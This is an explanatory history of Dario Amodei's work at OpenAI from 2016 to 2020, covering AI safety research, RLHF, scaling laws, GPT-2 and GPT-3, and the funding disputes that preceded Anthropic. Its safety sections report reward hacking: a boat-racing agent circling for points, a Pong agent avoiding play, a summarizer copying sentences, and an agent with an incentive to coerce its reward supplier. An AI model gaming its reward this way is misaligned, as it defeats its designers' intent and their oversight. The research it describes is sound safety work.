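# Dario Amodei at OpenAI, 2016 to 2020: safety research, scaling and the split that produced Anthropic

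## Why did Amodei join OpenAI, and what safety research did he do there?

Dario Amodei is an American AI researcher, a biophysicist by training, who heads the AI company Anthropic. From mid-2016 to December 2020 he worked at OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that later made ChatGPT. There he researched how to stop AI systems from doing harmful things their designers never intended, and worked on training increasingly large language models. He then left with six colleagues to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals.

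### The founding of OpenAI, and Amodei's way there

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders included Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator; Greg Brockman, an early employee of the payments company Stripe; Ilya Sutskever, a researcher at Google; and Elon Musk, who supplied much of the money. They announced that they would develop AI for the benefit of humanity as a whole, without needing to earn a financial return. They later said their goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

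OpenAI was founded partly out of fear. Altman had written that year that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", as Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* recalls. Musk worried about Google's growing hold on the technology, according to a 2025 profile of Amodei in the newsletter Big Technology. The founders also wanted to beat their competitors and eventually dominate them, according to Big Think's summary of the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*.

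Amodei came to AI through biology. He started graduate school at Princeton in theoretical physics, but switched to biology after his father died of a rare illness in 2006. Within four years, a new treatment made the illness, which had killed half its patients, almost always curable. At Princeton he studied the retina and co-invented a better sensor for recording its signals, and at Stanford he looked for proteins that would reveal metastatic cancer. He told Big Technology that the complexity of such problems "felt like it was beyond human scale", and that AI seemed the only technology that could close the gap. In November 2014 he joined the Chinese search company Baidu, where Andrew Ng was building an AI team with a budget of $100 million, and worked on speech recognition.

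That team broke up amid turf battles. Musk invited Amodei to the Menlo Park dinner that led to OpenAI, and Brockman tried to recruit him for the founding team. Amodei was unsure about such a young organisation and chose Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. Ten months later he changed his mind. Big Technology attributes this to frustration with a large company's bureaucracy, and Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal, in a 2026 account republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, say the talent OpenAI had gathered impressed him.

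When Amodei joined OpenAI, he already disagreed with Brockman about who should hear first about AI progress. Hagey and Jin report that early in 2016, in the house Amodei shared with his sister, Brockman argued that AI developers should tell all Americans what was coming. Amodei thought it would be better to tell the government first, because the speed of progress was such a sensitive subject. Brockman later saw a basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic in that conversation, though ten years of quarrels may have influenced his view.

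Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016 and led its safety team. He was research director by the time the language-model work began in 2018, became vice president of research in late 2019 and left in December 2020.

### Accidents, and a robot that cleans offices

His best-known safety paper came out in June 2016, while he was still at Google. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) aimed to turn AI safety, which most people then knew through talk of superintelligence, into a research programme. The other authors were Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of Berkeley, John Schulman of OpenAI and Dan Mané of Google. The paper dealt with accidents, cases in which a designer has one task in mind but the system built for it does something harmful and unexpected.

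"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design went wrong and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. In the first category, the designer has chosen the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for cleaning may knock over a vase because that route is faster, which is a *negative side effect*. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but nobody can list everything in an office that might break. A general penalty for changing the environment creates another problem, because the robot would also resist changes that other people make. A wrong objective can also lead to *reward hacking*, in which the robot earns its reward without doing the intended job. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for the amount of bleach it uses can pour the bleach down the drain.

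In other cases the designer knows the right objective, but checking it often is impractical. Office workers don't want to be asked about every object on the floor, although the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep a stray mobile phone. This is the problem of *scalable oversight*. The remaining two problems arise in learning. *Safe exploration* means letting the robot experiment with mopping strategies without ever trying a wet mop on an electrical outlet. *Distributional shift* is a difference between the training environment and the place where the robot is used, so habits that work in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor.

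"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" leaves out superintelligence because Amodei and his colleagues thought that extreme scenarios led to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and that ordinary machine learning already posed the same problems in a form researchers could test. They proposed experiments for these problems, such as a toy world where an agent must move a block past vases that nobody has told it to avoid. They still expected the problems to matter more as systems gained ability and autonomy, and their discussion of reward hacking includes an agent with an incentive to coerce or harm the person who supplies its reward.

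*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argues that bad objectives have common causes, in response to the objection that each is only a designer's mistake to be fixed case by case. For instance, a robot's sensors show only part of the office, and a measure that tracks success under normal conditions often stops tracking it once a system pushes hard on the measure. These causes may not have common remedies, and the paper presents its own remedies as preliminary ideas. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) still describes the paper's classification of problems as commonly cited, and tests three of the five problems against real cases to find what such frameworks leave out.

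Amodei soon had an example of reward hacking in a working system to add to that of the robot. At OpenAI he spent late nights with Brockman training agents to play video games, and in December 2016 he and Jack Clark, who later ran the laboratory's policy work, published a short post about an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat race in which players also score points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers rewarded the agent for points, reasonably assuming that a high score meant a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets repeatedly as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average. A single game proves little about how common such failures are.

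### Learning the goal from people

When designers cannot write down the right reward, a system may be able to learn it. The 2016 paper had suggested training a model to predict a reward that the agent seldom sees, and had proposed Atari games as a test. A year later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) carried out much of this proposal in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, with Amodei as the last of six authors. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Nobody knows how to define such a reward for scrambling an egg, but most people can tell a good attempt from a bad one. They cannot judge thousands of hours of attempts, so the method trains a second neural network, the reward model, to judge in their place.

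Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts it to earn as much reward as possible from the reward model.
2. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls a tie or declines to compare them.
3. The reward model adjusts itself to fit all the choices people have made so far.

The link between a choice and a reward is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, which works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. Write $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the total reward that the model gives to each clip, added up over all its moments. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is then

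$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If the first clip totals 2 and the second totals 1, the probability is $e^2 / (e^2 + e^1)$, or about 7.39 / 10.11, which is 73 per cent. The probability depends only on the difference between the totals, so any two equal totals give 50 per cent and any lead of 3 gives 95 per cent.

The network is then trained to reduce a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if they pick clip 2, and the larger penalty changes the network's rewards more. People sometimes make mistakes, so the researchers assumed that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the predicted probability of clip 1 from 73 to 71 per cent.

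The results were good, with some odd gaps. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough for agents to perform nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. In the best-known demonstration, the researchers themselves gave about 900 judgments in under an hour, and a one-legged simulated robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it, although nobody had written a reward for backflips.

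Atari games were harder. The team tried seven, using 5,500 human comparisons for each, and also ran versions in which a program made the comparisons from the true score. Agents trained on the program's comparisons came near ordinary reinforcement learning in Pong and BeamRider, but never matched it in Breakout or Space Invaders. Agents trained on human comparisons usually did about as well as those or slightly worse. In Q*bert, the agent that learned from people could not finish the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent that learned from people beat the standard algorithm because they gave credit for any progress towards passing another car.

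When Christiano and colleagues collected all the human comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, which led to endless rallies. Like the boat example, this showed reward hacking, but here the reward was learned from human judgments. The remedy was to keep collecting comparisons during training. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 judgments cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

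### From backflips to chatbots

Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, including Amodei and Christiano, applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). People chose the best of several passages written by a version of the language model GPT-2, and the researchers used those choices to train it. The model learned to continue a story in a cheerful tone from about 5,000 judgments. When trained to summarize with 60,000 judgments, it mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the researchers suspected that hurried raters were rewarding copying because it is easy to check. Big Technology writes that OpenAI tuned GPT-2 in this way, which is true of these experiments, but the GPT-2 that OpenAI had announced in February 2019 was trained only to predict text.

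Nisan Stiennon and colleagues got better results in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), with closer supervision of the raters. Readers preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those from a model about nine times larger that had only imitated human examples. Optimizing too strongly for the reward model's score still eventually made the summaries worse.

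In a 2025 Scientific American interview, *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, Karen Hao says that many companies have adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and that tens of thousands of workers teach chatbots what a good answer is. She describes a woman who waited months for a task on one platform and then worked 22 hours straight to feed her children.

### Who invented what

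Many profiles give Amodei too much credit for reinforcement learning from human feedback. His own website calls him "the co-inventor" of the method, and 龙, in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, a Chinese article about the split, says his team pioneered it. But the 2017 paper, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", cites many earlier papers on learning from human ratings and rankings. It says that its algorithm takes the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues, and that its main contribution is extending this approach to deep neural networks and much harder tasks. Christiano is the first author. Three of the six authors, Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, worked at DeepMind, Google's other AI laboratory, and were never on a team of Amodei's.

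The paper doesn't state who did what. In machine learning, the last author listed is usually a senior researcher who guided the work. That would fit Amodei's role as head of a safety team, but it is an inference from custom. The 2020 summarisation paper named Christiano as team lead. Christiano also influenced *Concrete Problems*, whose passage on learning from scarce rewards draws on an informal essay from his blog, according to a footnote. Amodei's claim to credit for that paper as a whole is much firmer, since it lists him and Chris Olah as equal first contributors. Big Technology's description of Amodei as having "helped pioneer" RLHF seems about right.

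### Where the inside story comes from

From here on, published papers cover less and less of the story, and most of the rest comes from four journalistic accounts. Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) draws on interviews with more than 260 people, according to Big Think. The Nation (2025) says that over 90 of them were current or former OpenAI staff, and that she used company memos and Slack messages but had little direct access to the company. Hagey and Jin spoke to an unstated number of current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders, and they quote an email from Altman to OpenAI's board. For their New Yorker investigation of April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz had memos by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took at OpenAI, according to Tech Brew. Kevin Roose, for *The AGI Chronicles* (October 2026), drew on more than 150 interviews with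 insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to his website, and on unpublished company documents. Hardly any of these witnesses are neutral. Amodei and Sutskever both left to start rival companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public when the 2026 accounts appeared. VandeHei's *How to think about the AI gods* (2026) reports, based on Roose's work, that Amodei, Musk and many other former colleagues loathe Altman. Altman and Brockman have reputations to defend. Amodei's notes have the advantage of dating from the events, but he wrote them as a party to the quarrel.

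## What was the scaling bet, and how did it lead to GPT-2 and GPT-3?

While Amodei led safety research, he also argued that OpenAI should bet on scale. He expected simple learning systems to keep improving if researchers trained them with more data and more computing power. He told Big Technology that he had seen hints of this at Baidu, where speech recognition improved along "very smooth trends" as his team enlarged its models.

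### The Big Blob of Compute

Amodei set out the argument in an internal memo, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In February 2026 he restated it for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Clever new techniques don't matter very much, he said, and only a few things do. He thought he had listed seven:

1. the amount of raw compute;
2. the quantity of data;
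3. the quality of the data, which should cover a broad range;
4. the length of training;
5. an objective that a system can go on pursuing as it grows, such as predicting text or reaching a goal by trial and error;
6. and 7. normalization and conditioning, or similar techniques that keep the arithmetic stable in a very large network.

Amodei's memo lists more conditions than the summary "bigger models are smarter" suggests. A huge network could still fail to meet them if its data were narrow.

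The memo's date is uncertain. Amodei says 2017, and so does 龙, who summarizes Roose's reporting and gives the memo's length as 26 pages. But Amodei also told Patel that GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model, "had just come out" at the time, and OpenAI released it in June 2018. He may have been thinking of early results inside the company, since he also remembers Alec Radford working on GPT-1 in 2017. The year has some bearing on who was first, because Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu published smooth scaling trends for language, images and speech in December 2017.

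Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, published a short essay, "The Bitter Lesson", in March 2019, and Amodei calls its hypothesis basically the same as his own. Sutton argued from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where general methods that could use more computation had eventually beaten programs with human knowledge built in. Amodei's memo was more practical, listing what to increase and what to keep stable while doing so.

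龙 also credits the memo with steering OpenAI towards language models, but Amodei says it wasn't about language in particular, and that robotics and game-playing were equally active subjects at the time.

In May 2018 Amodei and Danny Hernandez published "AI and Compute", which estimated that the amount of computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, the usual pace of computer chips, would have given a sevenfold increase. The estimate didn't cover how much the extra computation improved the models.

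### GPT-2

A language model is a network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. GPT-1 had about 117 million parameters and learned from a collection of books. Amodei recalls that better predictions on such narrow material didn't carry over well to other kinds of writing.

For GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, Radford and his colleagues gathered a much wider range of text. They collected about 8 million documents from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links with at least three "karma", Reddit's score for approval by other users. The model had much the same design as GPT-1 but 1.5 billion parameters, thirteen times as many.

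Surprisingly, GPT-2 could do tasks it had not been trained for. It set records on seven of eight standard tests of text prediction. It could translate a little between English and French, although a filter had removed all but 10 megabytes of French from its training text. Amodei recalled to Patel that he gave the model a list of house sizes and prices and it continued the pattern, in effect fitting a line through the data, though the results were "not great."

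GPT-2 was still poor as a practical tool. It scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, and got 4 per cent right on Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, called such results far inferior to those of models trained for each task. But the larger versions of GPT-2 had done better than the smaller ones, and *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) gives this as OpenAI's reason for building a much larger model.

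### The scaling laws

Before spending that much, OpenAI wanted to know what it would get for the money. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained many models, with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over a text. A lower loss means better prediction.

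The loss fell along a power law. For the number of parameters $N$, with enough data and training, they found

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of about 2.30. A model ten times larger has a loss $10^{-0.076}$, or 0.84, times as high, which is 1.93. In terms of probability, the typical chance that the model gives to the correct token rises from about 10 to 14 per cent. Data and compute follow formulas of the same shape, each of which holds when nothing else is the bottleneck:

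| What grows | Exponent | Loss after a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 0.84 of the original | about 9,000-fold |
| Data | 0.095 | 0.80 of the original | about 1,500-fold |
| Compute, spent in the best way | 0.050 | 0.89 of the original | about 1,000,000-fold |

Progress was predictable, but the last column shows that each step cost far more than the one before, which made this a bet for rich laboratories. The formulas predict only the loss, and nobody could tell from them which abilities a model with a given loss would have.

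One finding that fitted the memo especially well was that the shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of GPT-2's design, which had 48 narrower ones. But nearly all these models were Transformers, a type of network that Google researchers had invented in 2017, so the experiments showed only that adjusting a good design gains little, not that the choice of design doesn't matter.

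Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training data. They advised using most additional compute for larger models, which learn more from each token, and ending training well before the model stopped improving. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.4 times as large and trained on only about 1.9 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces GPT-3's size to this advice.

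The advice was wrong about how to divide compute between model size and data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that size and data should grow at the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens for each parameter. They attributed the earlier result partly to a training schedule that Kaplan's team had not adjusted to the length of each run. They then built Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that beat DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher using the same compute. GPT-3, OpenAI's most expensive model, had been trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. By Hoffmann's rule, its compute would have suited a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on about a trillion tokens. The basic bet still held, since loss continued to fall smoothly with compute.

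### GPT-3

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and trained on 300 billion tokens. Training took about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations in all. A machine performing a million billion operations a second would take ten years to do them.

Big Technology reports that OpenAI gave Amodei 50 to 60 per cent of its compute for the project, which cost tens of millions of dollars.

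GPT-3's training text came mainly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which the team filtered from 45 terabytes down to 570 gigabytes. They added books, Wikipedia and an enlarged version of the collection of web pages linked from Reddit, and sampled the better sources more often. Training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl. The architecture was almost the same as GPT-2's.

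Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller models to test whether the power law would hold. It held, with at most a slight bend, as compute rose to a hundred times the most used in the earlier experiments.

The more important result was that GPT-3 could do a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Until then, getting a language model to do a job well had usually meant retraining it on thousands of examples. A user could now give GPT-3 some English sentences with their French translations, then add a sentence for it to translate. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning, and found that larger models generally gained more from the examples. On the quiz questions of TriviaQA, GPT-3 got 64 per cent right with no examples and 71 per cent with a prompt full of them, better than earlier systems trained for that test. On Natural Questions,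 where GPT-2 had scored 4 per cent, GPT-3 scored 15 per cent without examples and 30 per cent with them.

GPT-3's results also directly countered a 2020 argument by Yonatan Bisk and colleagues that ever larger hardware and datasets were not the way forward. Part of their evidence was that doubling a model's size had recently gained only 1.5 points on LAMBADA, a test in which a model must supply the last word of a passage. GPT-3 raised the LAMBADA record from 68 to 76 per cent, and to 86 when it was given examples showing that the answer was a single word.

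Brown and colleagues were frank about GPT-3's weaknesses. It repeated itself, contradicted itself and became incoherent in long passages. It had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. When asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it did barely better than chance. It could unscramble 39 per cent of words whose letters had been rotated, but less than 1 per cent of words spelled backwards. It also reproduced prejudices from the web, associating 83 per cent of 388 occupations more strongly with men than with women.

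The GPT-3 team acknowledged that a bug had let some test questions into the training text and that retraining would have cost too much. They estimated that the effect on most scores was small and withheld several results they couldn't trust. They also couldn't tell whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from a prompt or only recognized tasks from its training.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, warned that ever larger models that only predict text would probably "hit limits" and need help from some other approach. It suggested learning the objective from people, reinforcement learning and adding images. Amodei, the chief advocate of scaling, co-wrote the paper, so even he didn't present scale alone as enough.

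### Who did what

OpenAI's papers are a better source on who deserves credit than later profiles, because the two from 2020 list each person's contributions. The GPT-1 and GPT-2 papers list only the authors' names.

| | GPT-1 (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | Scaling laws (2020) | GPT-3 (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alec Radford | first author | joint first author | code and datasets | first showed in-context learning; data; advice |
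| Ilya Sutskever | last author | joint last author | none listed | "early advocate" of scaling such models; advice |
| Jared Kaplan | none listed | none listed | joint leader | predicted further gains; guided size and data |
| Sam McCandlish | none listed | none listed | joint leader | same prediction; led the scaling analysis |
| Tom Brown | none listed | none listed | code | joint first author; built and trained the models |
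| Dario Amodei | none listed | joint last author | "guidance throughout" | "designed and led the research" |

Amodei's website says he led the development of language models like GPT-2 and GPT-3. The GPT-3 paper fully supports this, and also lists him among those who built the models and ran the training experiments. The claim fits GPT-2 less closely, because Radford had started the line of work and was joint first author with Jeffrey Wu, while Amodei shared the senior author position with Sutskever.

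Amodei was not the only one who believed in scale. The GPT-3 paper credits Kaplan and McCandlish with predicting that a giant language model would keep improving, and Sutskever with advocating scale early on. Amodei argued for the general idea, supported the people who measured it and then ran the expensive experiment that tested it.

### Why would a safety researcher build larger models?

Anthropic's 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, published after its founders had left OpenAI, gives the clearest case for doing safety research on large models. It argues that some safety methods work only on large models and some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, so research on small models can miss both. OpenAI's experiments with human feedback illustrate the point about methods, because raters can't teach a model to write better summaries until it can write some worth comparing.

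A second argument for building AI carefully starts from the scaling trends. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said his group had measured the trends on models costing $1,000 to $10,000 and expected them to hold at costs of up to $10 billion. If they did, AI would transform the economy and national security, and those who saw this coming had to build it carefully. He said OpenAI's leaders generally accepted the scaling hypothesis, but he came to think they didn't take its consequences seriously. Jack Clark made the same argument to Big Technology, saying that anyone who assumes the technology will become as smart as a person can't help worrying about safety.

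Before GPT-3's training began, Amodei's safety team feared that the model might reach AGI, according to an article in The Information that appears in translation in 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026). The finished model fell far short of AGI. But the fear is awkward for the safety case, because the people who thought GPT-3 might be that powerful went on to train it.

Karen Hao makes the main criticism in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of *Empire of AI*. She writes that much of what made OpenAI commercially successful began as safety projects, including the scaling laws, code generation and learning from human feedback. Many safety researchers came to feel that Altman had taken their work and used it in ways that went against their values. Hao is about as critical of the researchers, because in her view both camps treated AGI as more or less inevitable and claimed the moral authority to control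 it.

Blaming Altman answers only part of this. Anyone could have foreseen that a method for making language models better would also make them easier to sell. The stronger defence is that other companies would have built such models anyway. By early 2020 other companies had built three models, with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters. But all three came after GPT-2, and GPT-3 was ten times larger than the largest of them. Google had invented the Transformer and, in Big Technology's words, "mostly sat on it". OpenAI probably made the race start sooner, though it is unclear by how much. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the later rivalry between the two companies sped up the boom again.

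Anthropic acknowledges in its statement that safety research could speed up the deployment of harmful technology. Amodei replies that a careful company at the frontier can set an example. He told CFR that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for about six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, to avoid starting a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the race started anyway. The leap from GPT-2 to GPT-3 also benefited safety, which critics should take into account. Hao reports that it convinced many people that the risks were urgent, and that funding for safety research linked to the effective altruism movement passed $100 million a year in 2021 and 2022, more than double its earlier average.

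### The bet in late 2026

The scaling bet has been very successful as a forecast of AI ability. Amodei says that in 2019 he gave it about a 50 per cent chance. In 2020, GPT-3 couldn't reliably spell a word backwards. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

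Text prediction alone wasn't enough, as the GPT-3 paper had warned. Developers now add a long phase of reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming. Amodei told Patel that this phase scales in the same way as text prediction. Other companies have published results on mathematics contests in which scores rise by about the same number of points each time training time is multiplied by the same factor, and he says Anthropic sees this pattern across a wide variety of tasks. He also expects that, as with GPT-2, models will gain general skills only if their training is broad.

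Patel pointed out that nobody has published a scaling law for reinforcement learning comparable to the ones for text prediction. Outsiders could check Kaplan's exponents, and DeepMind checked his advice and corrected it. Outsiders have to rely on the companies' own statements for much of the newer claim about reinforcement learning.

Amodei cites Sutton's essay in support of his view, but Sutton himself doubts language models. In Patel's paraphrase, Sutton objects that a system that could really learn as people do wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice tasks to learn to use a spreadsheet. Amodei grants that this is a puzzle, since models train on trillions of words, more than any person ever sees. He answers that training resembles something between human evolution and human learning, because a network starts with random numbers while a baby's brain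 starts with a great deal already in place. He guesses that the puzzle "probably doesn't matter".

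## What did he dispute about funding, Microsoft and products?

Larger models needed far more money than a charity could easily raise. By the autumn of 2017 Musk, OpenAI's biggest donor, had demanded majority control of a for-profit version of OpenAI that the founders were discussing. Sutskever replied, for himself and Brockman, that this could make Musk a dictator over AGI, and Musk left in February 2018. For the next three years Amodei argued with his colleagues about who should fund OpenAI instead and what it could promise them in return.

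### The Countries plan

That autumn Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on ethics and policy. Hedley gave the executives a presentation on how to avoid an arms race in AI. It suggested that OpenAI could form a coalition of the leading laboratories, which would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley told Farrow and Marantz of the New Yorker that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI would raise more money and win. According to Hagey and Jin's account in To Vima, the presentation gave Brockman the idea that OpenAI could raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman suggested the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, so as not to destabilize the world order.

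Staff came to call this the Countries plan. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Farrow and Marantz that Brockman wanted to set up a prisoner's dilemma among nations. If no country pays, each keeps its money and none gains an advantage. But if a country refuses and a rival pays, the rival could control the most powerful technology ever built. Paying is therefore safer whatever the others do, so every country pays and only OpenAI gains.

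Brockman and Sutskever had a reason for the plan, according to 龙's summary of Roose's reporting. They thought AGI mattered so much to national security that governments would eventually take it from private companies, so OpenAI might as well sell it first and spend the money on research.

In December 2017 Amodei sent Brockman, Sutskever and other executives an email opposing the plan. He argued that it would worsen an arms race, could lead to human rights atrocities and would destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy. 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), another Chinese summary of Roose, adds that he feared OpenAI would lose control over how governments used AGI. He also asked how OpenAI could claim to serve all of humanity once it was selling future access. Hagey and Jin write that he saw selling AGI to Russia and China as close to treason and considered resigning.

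He did not object to dealing with governments as such. In a talk a month before the email, he had warned national security specialists in Washington that new AI systems might act too fast for people to supervise or even understand, according to 凤凰网's translation of The Information's profile.

Brockman maintains that he never seriously considered auctioning AI to governments. OpenAI told the New Yorker that staff had discussed ways to encourage cooperation between nations, something like an International Space Station for AI. It told Roose that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

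The two sides may partly be describing different stages of the plan. According to 量子位's summary, the executives first considered a consortium of countries that would develop AGI together and share the benefits, and only later considered having countries such as the United States, China and Russia bid against each other for priority access. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026) also describes a plan about access. OpenAI's denial could be literally true if "selling AGI" means handing it over, but selling priority access to the highest bidders is not very different.

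The evidence that executives took the idea seriously is fairly strong. Roose had five sources and Amodei's email, and Farrow and Marantz report that executives presented the plan at a company meeting and discussed it with at least one potential donor. In *OpenAI #16*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) also concludes from the New Yorker's reporting that the plan was "actually rather serious".

Accounts differ on how the plan ended. Farrow and Marantz write that OpenAI dropped it within the month, after several employees talked about quitting. Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, also reports the talk of quitting but says the plan ended months later. 龙 writes that OpenAI shelved it when Microsoft invested. That investment came about a year and a half after Amodei's email, so the threat of resignations seems the better explanation.

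### More ways to raise money

In the summer of 2017, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. An official who looked into the claim found no evidence for it and took it for a sales pitch. Altman says he doesn't recall describing China's efforts in exactly that way.

In January 2018, at a hotel in Los Angeles, Altman presented a plan for a cryptocurrency that people could exchange for time on OpenAI's future AGI. Amodei called the idea "absurd on its face" in his notes and asked whether Vladimir Putin would end up owning some of the tokens. He later counted it among the warnings about Altman that he should have taken more seriously.

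Documents from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, include an email in Altman's favour. He wrote to Musk that same month that the safety team had many concerns about selling such tokens, and that he wanted to hear from the whole staff before going further. Musk refused to support the sale.

Brockman's diary, another document from the lawsuit, is less flattering. In 2017 he wrote that OpenAI couldn't claim to be committed to its nonprofit form, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose.) He also asked himself what would "take me to $1B", though another entry suggests he would be happy not to get rich if nobody else did. According to Amodei's notes, Brockman said he wanted "money and power", which Brockman disputes.

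### The charter

By 2018 Amodei saw OpenAI's plans as "a rotating set of schemes to raise money", and he wanted a clear statement of what it would and would not do. OpenAI published one, its charter, in April 2018. In the most unusual part, the merge-and-assist clause, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI before it did. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

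The clause was meant to prevent a race when one would be most dangerous. Two laboratories that are nearly level both have a reason to skip safety tests, since whichever stops to test may lose. If the one behind gives up and lends its staff and computers to the leader, the leader can slow down without losing. But OpenAI left itself to judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to success, so it would never have to help a competitor if it thought badly of them all.

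Amodei has said that he started drafting the charter early in 2018 and argued for the clause during weeks of talks with Altman and Brockman. Hagey and Jin report that he was annoyed when Brockman, who had contributed less to the charter, discussed it on a podcast. Both accounts seem to rest largely on Amodei's own view. OpenAI's introduction to the charter names no authors and mentions two years of work and comments from many people inside and outside the organization. Amodei was probably a main author, but others also contributed.

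In 2018, according to 凤凰网, he also proposed requiring any company or government that sought access to AGI through OpenAI's planned for-profit arm to respect democracy and human rights. Other managers defeated the proposal, objecting that OpenAI was in no position to judge governments and companies by such standards. The objection has some merit because OpenAI was a research laboratory, but selling to anyone who can pay is also a decision about who should have the technology.

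### The capped-profit company

OpenAI announced a new company, OpenAI LP, in March 2019, explaining that it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff. The nonprofit's board kept control, and investors' returns were limited. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

OpenAI did need money, and Amodei's own bet on scale was increasing that need. OpenAI has since said that as a nonprofit it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

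Holden Karnofsky, a board member, objected to the conversion. He was married to Dario's sister, Daniela Amodei, who also worked at OpenAI. He thought the new structure severely undervalued the nonprofit and told the board, "I can't do that in good faith." If he was right, a charity was handing its researchers and technology to private investors too cheaply.

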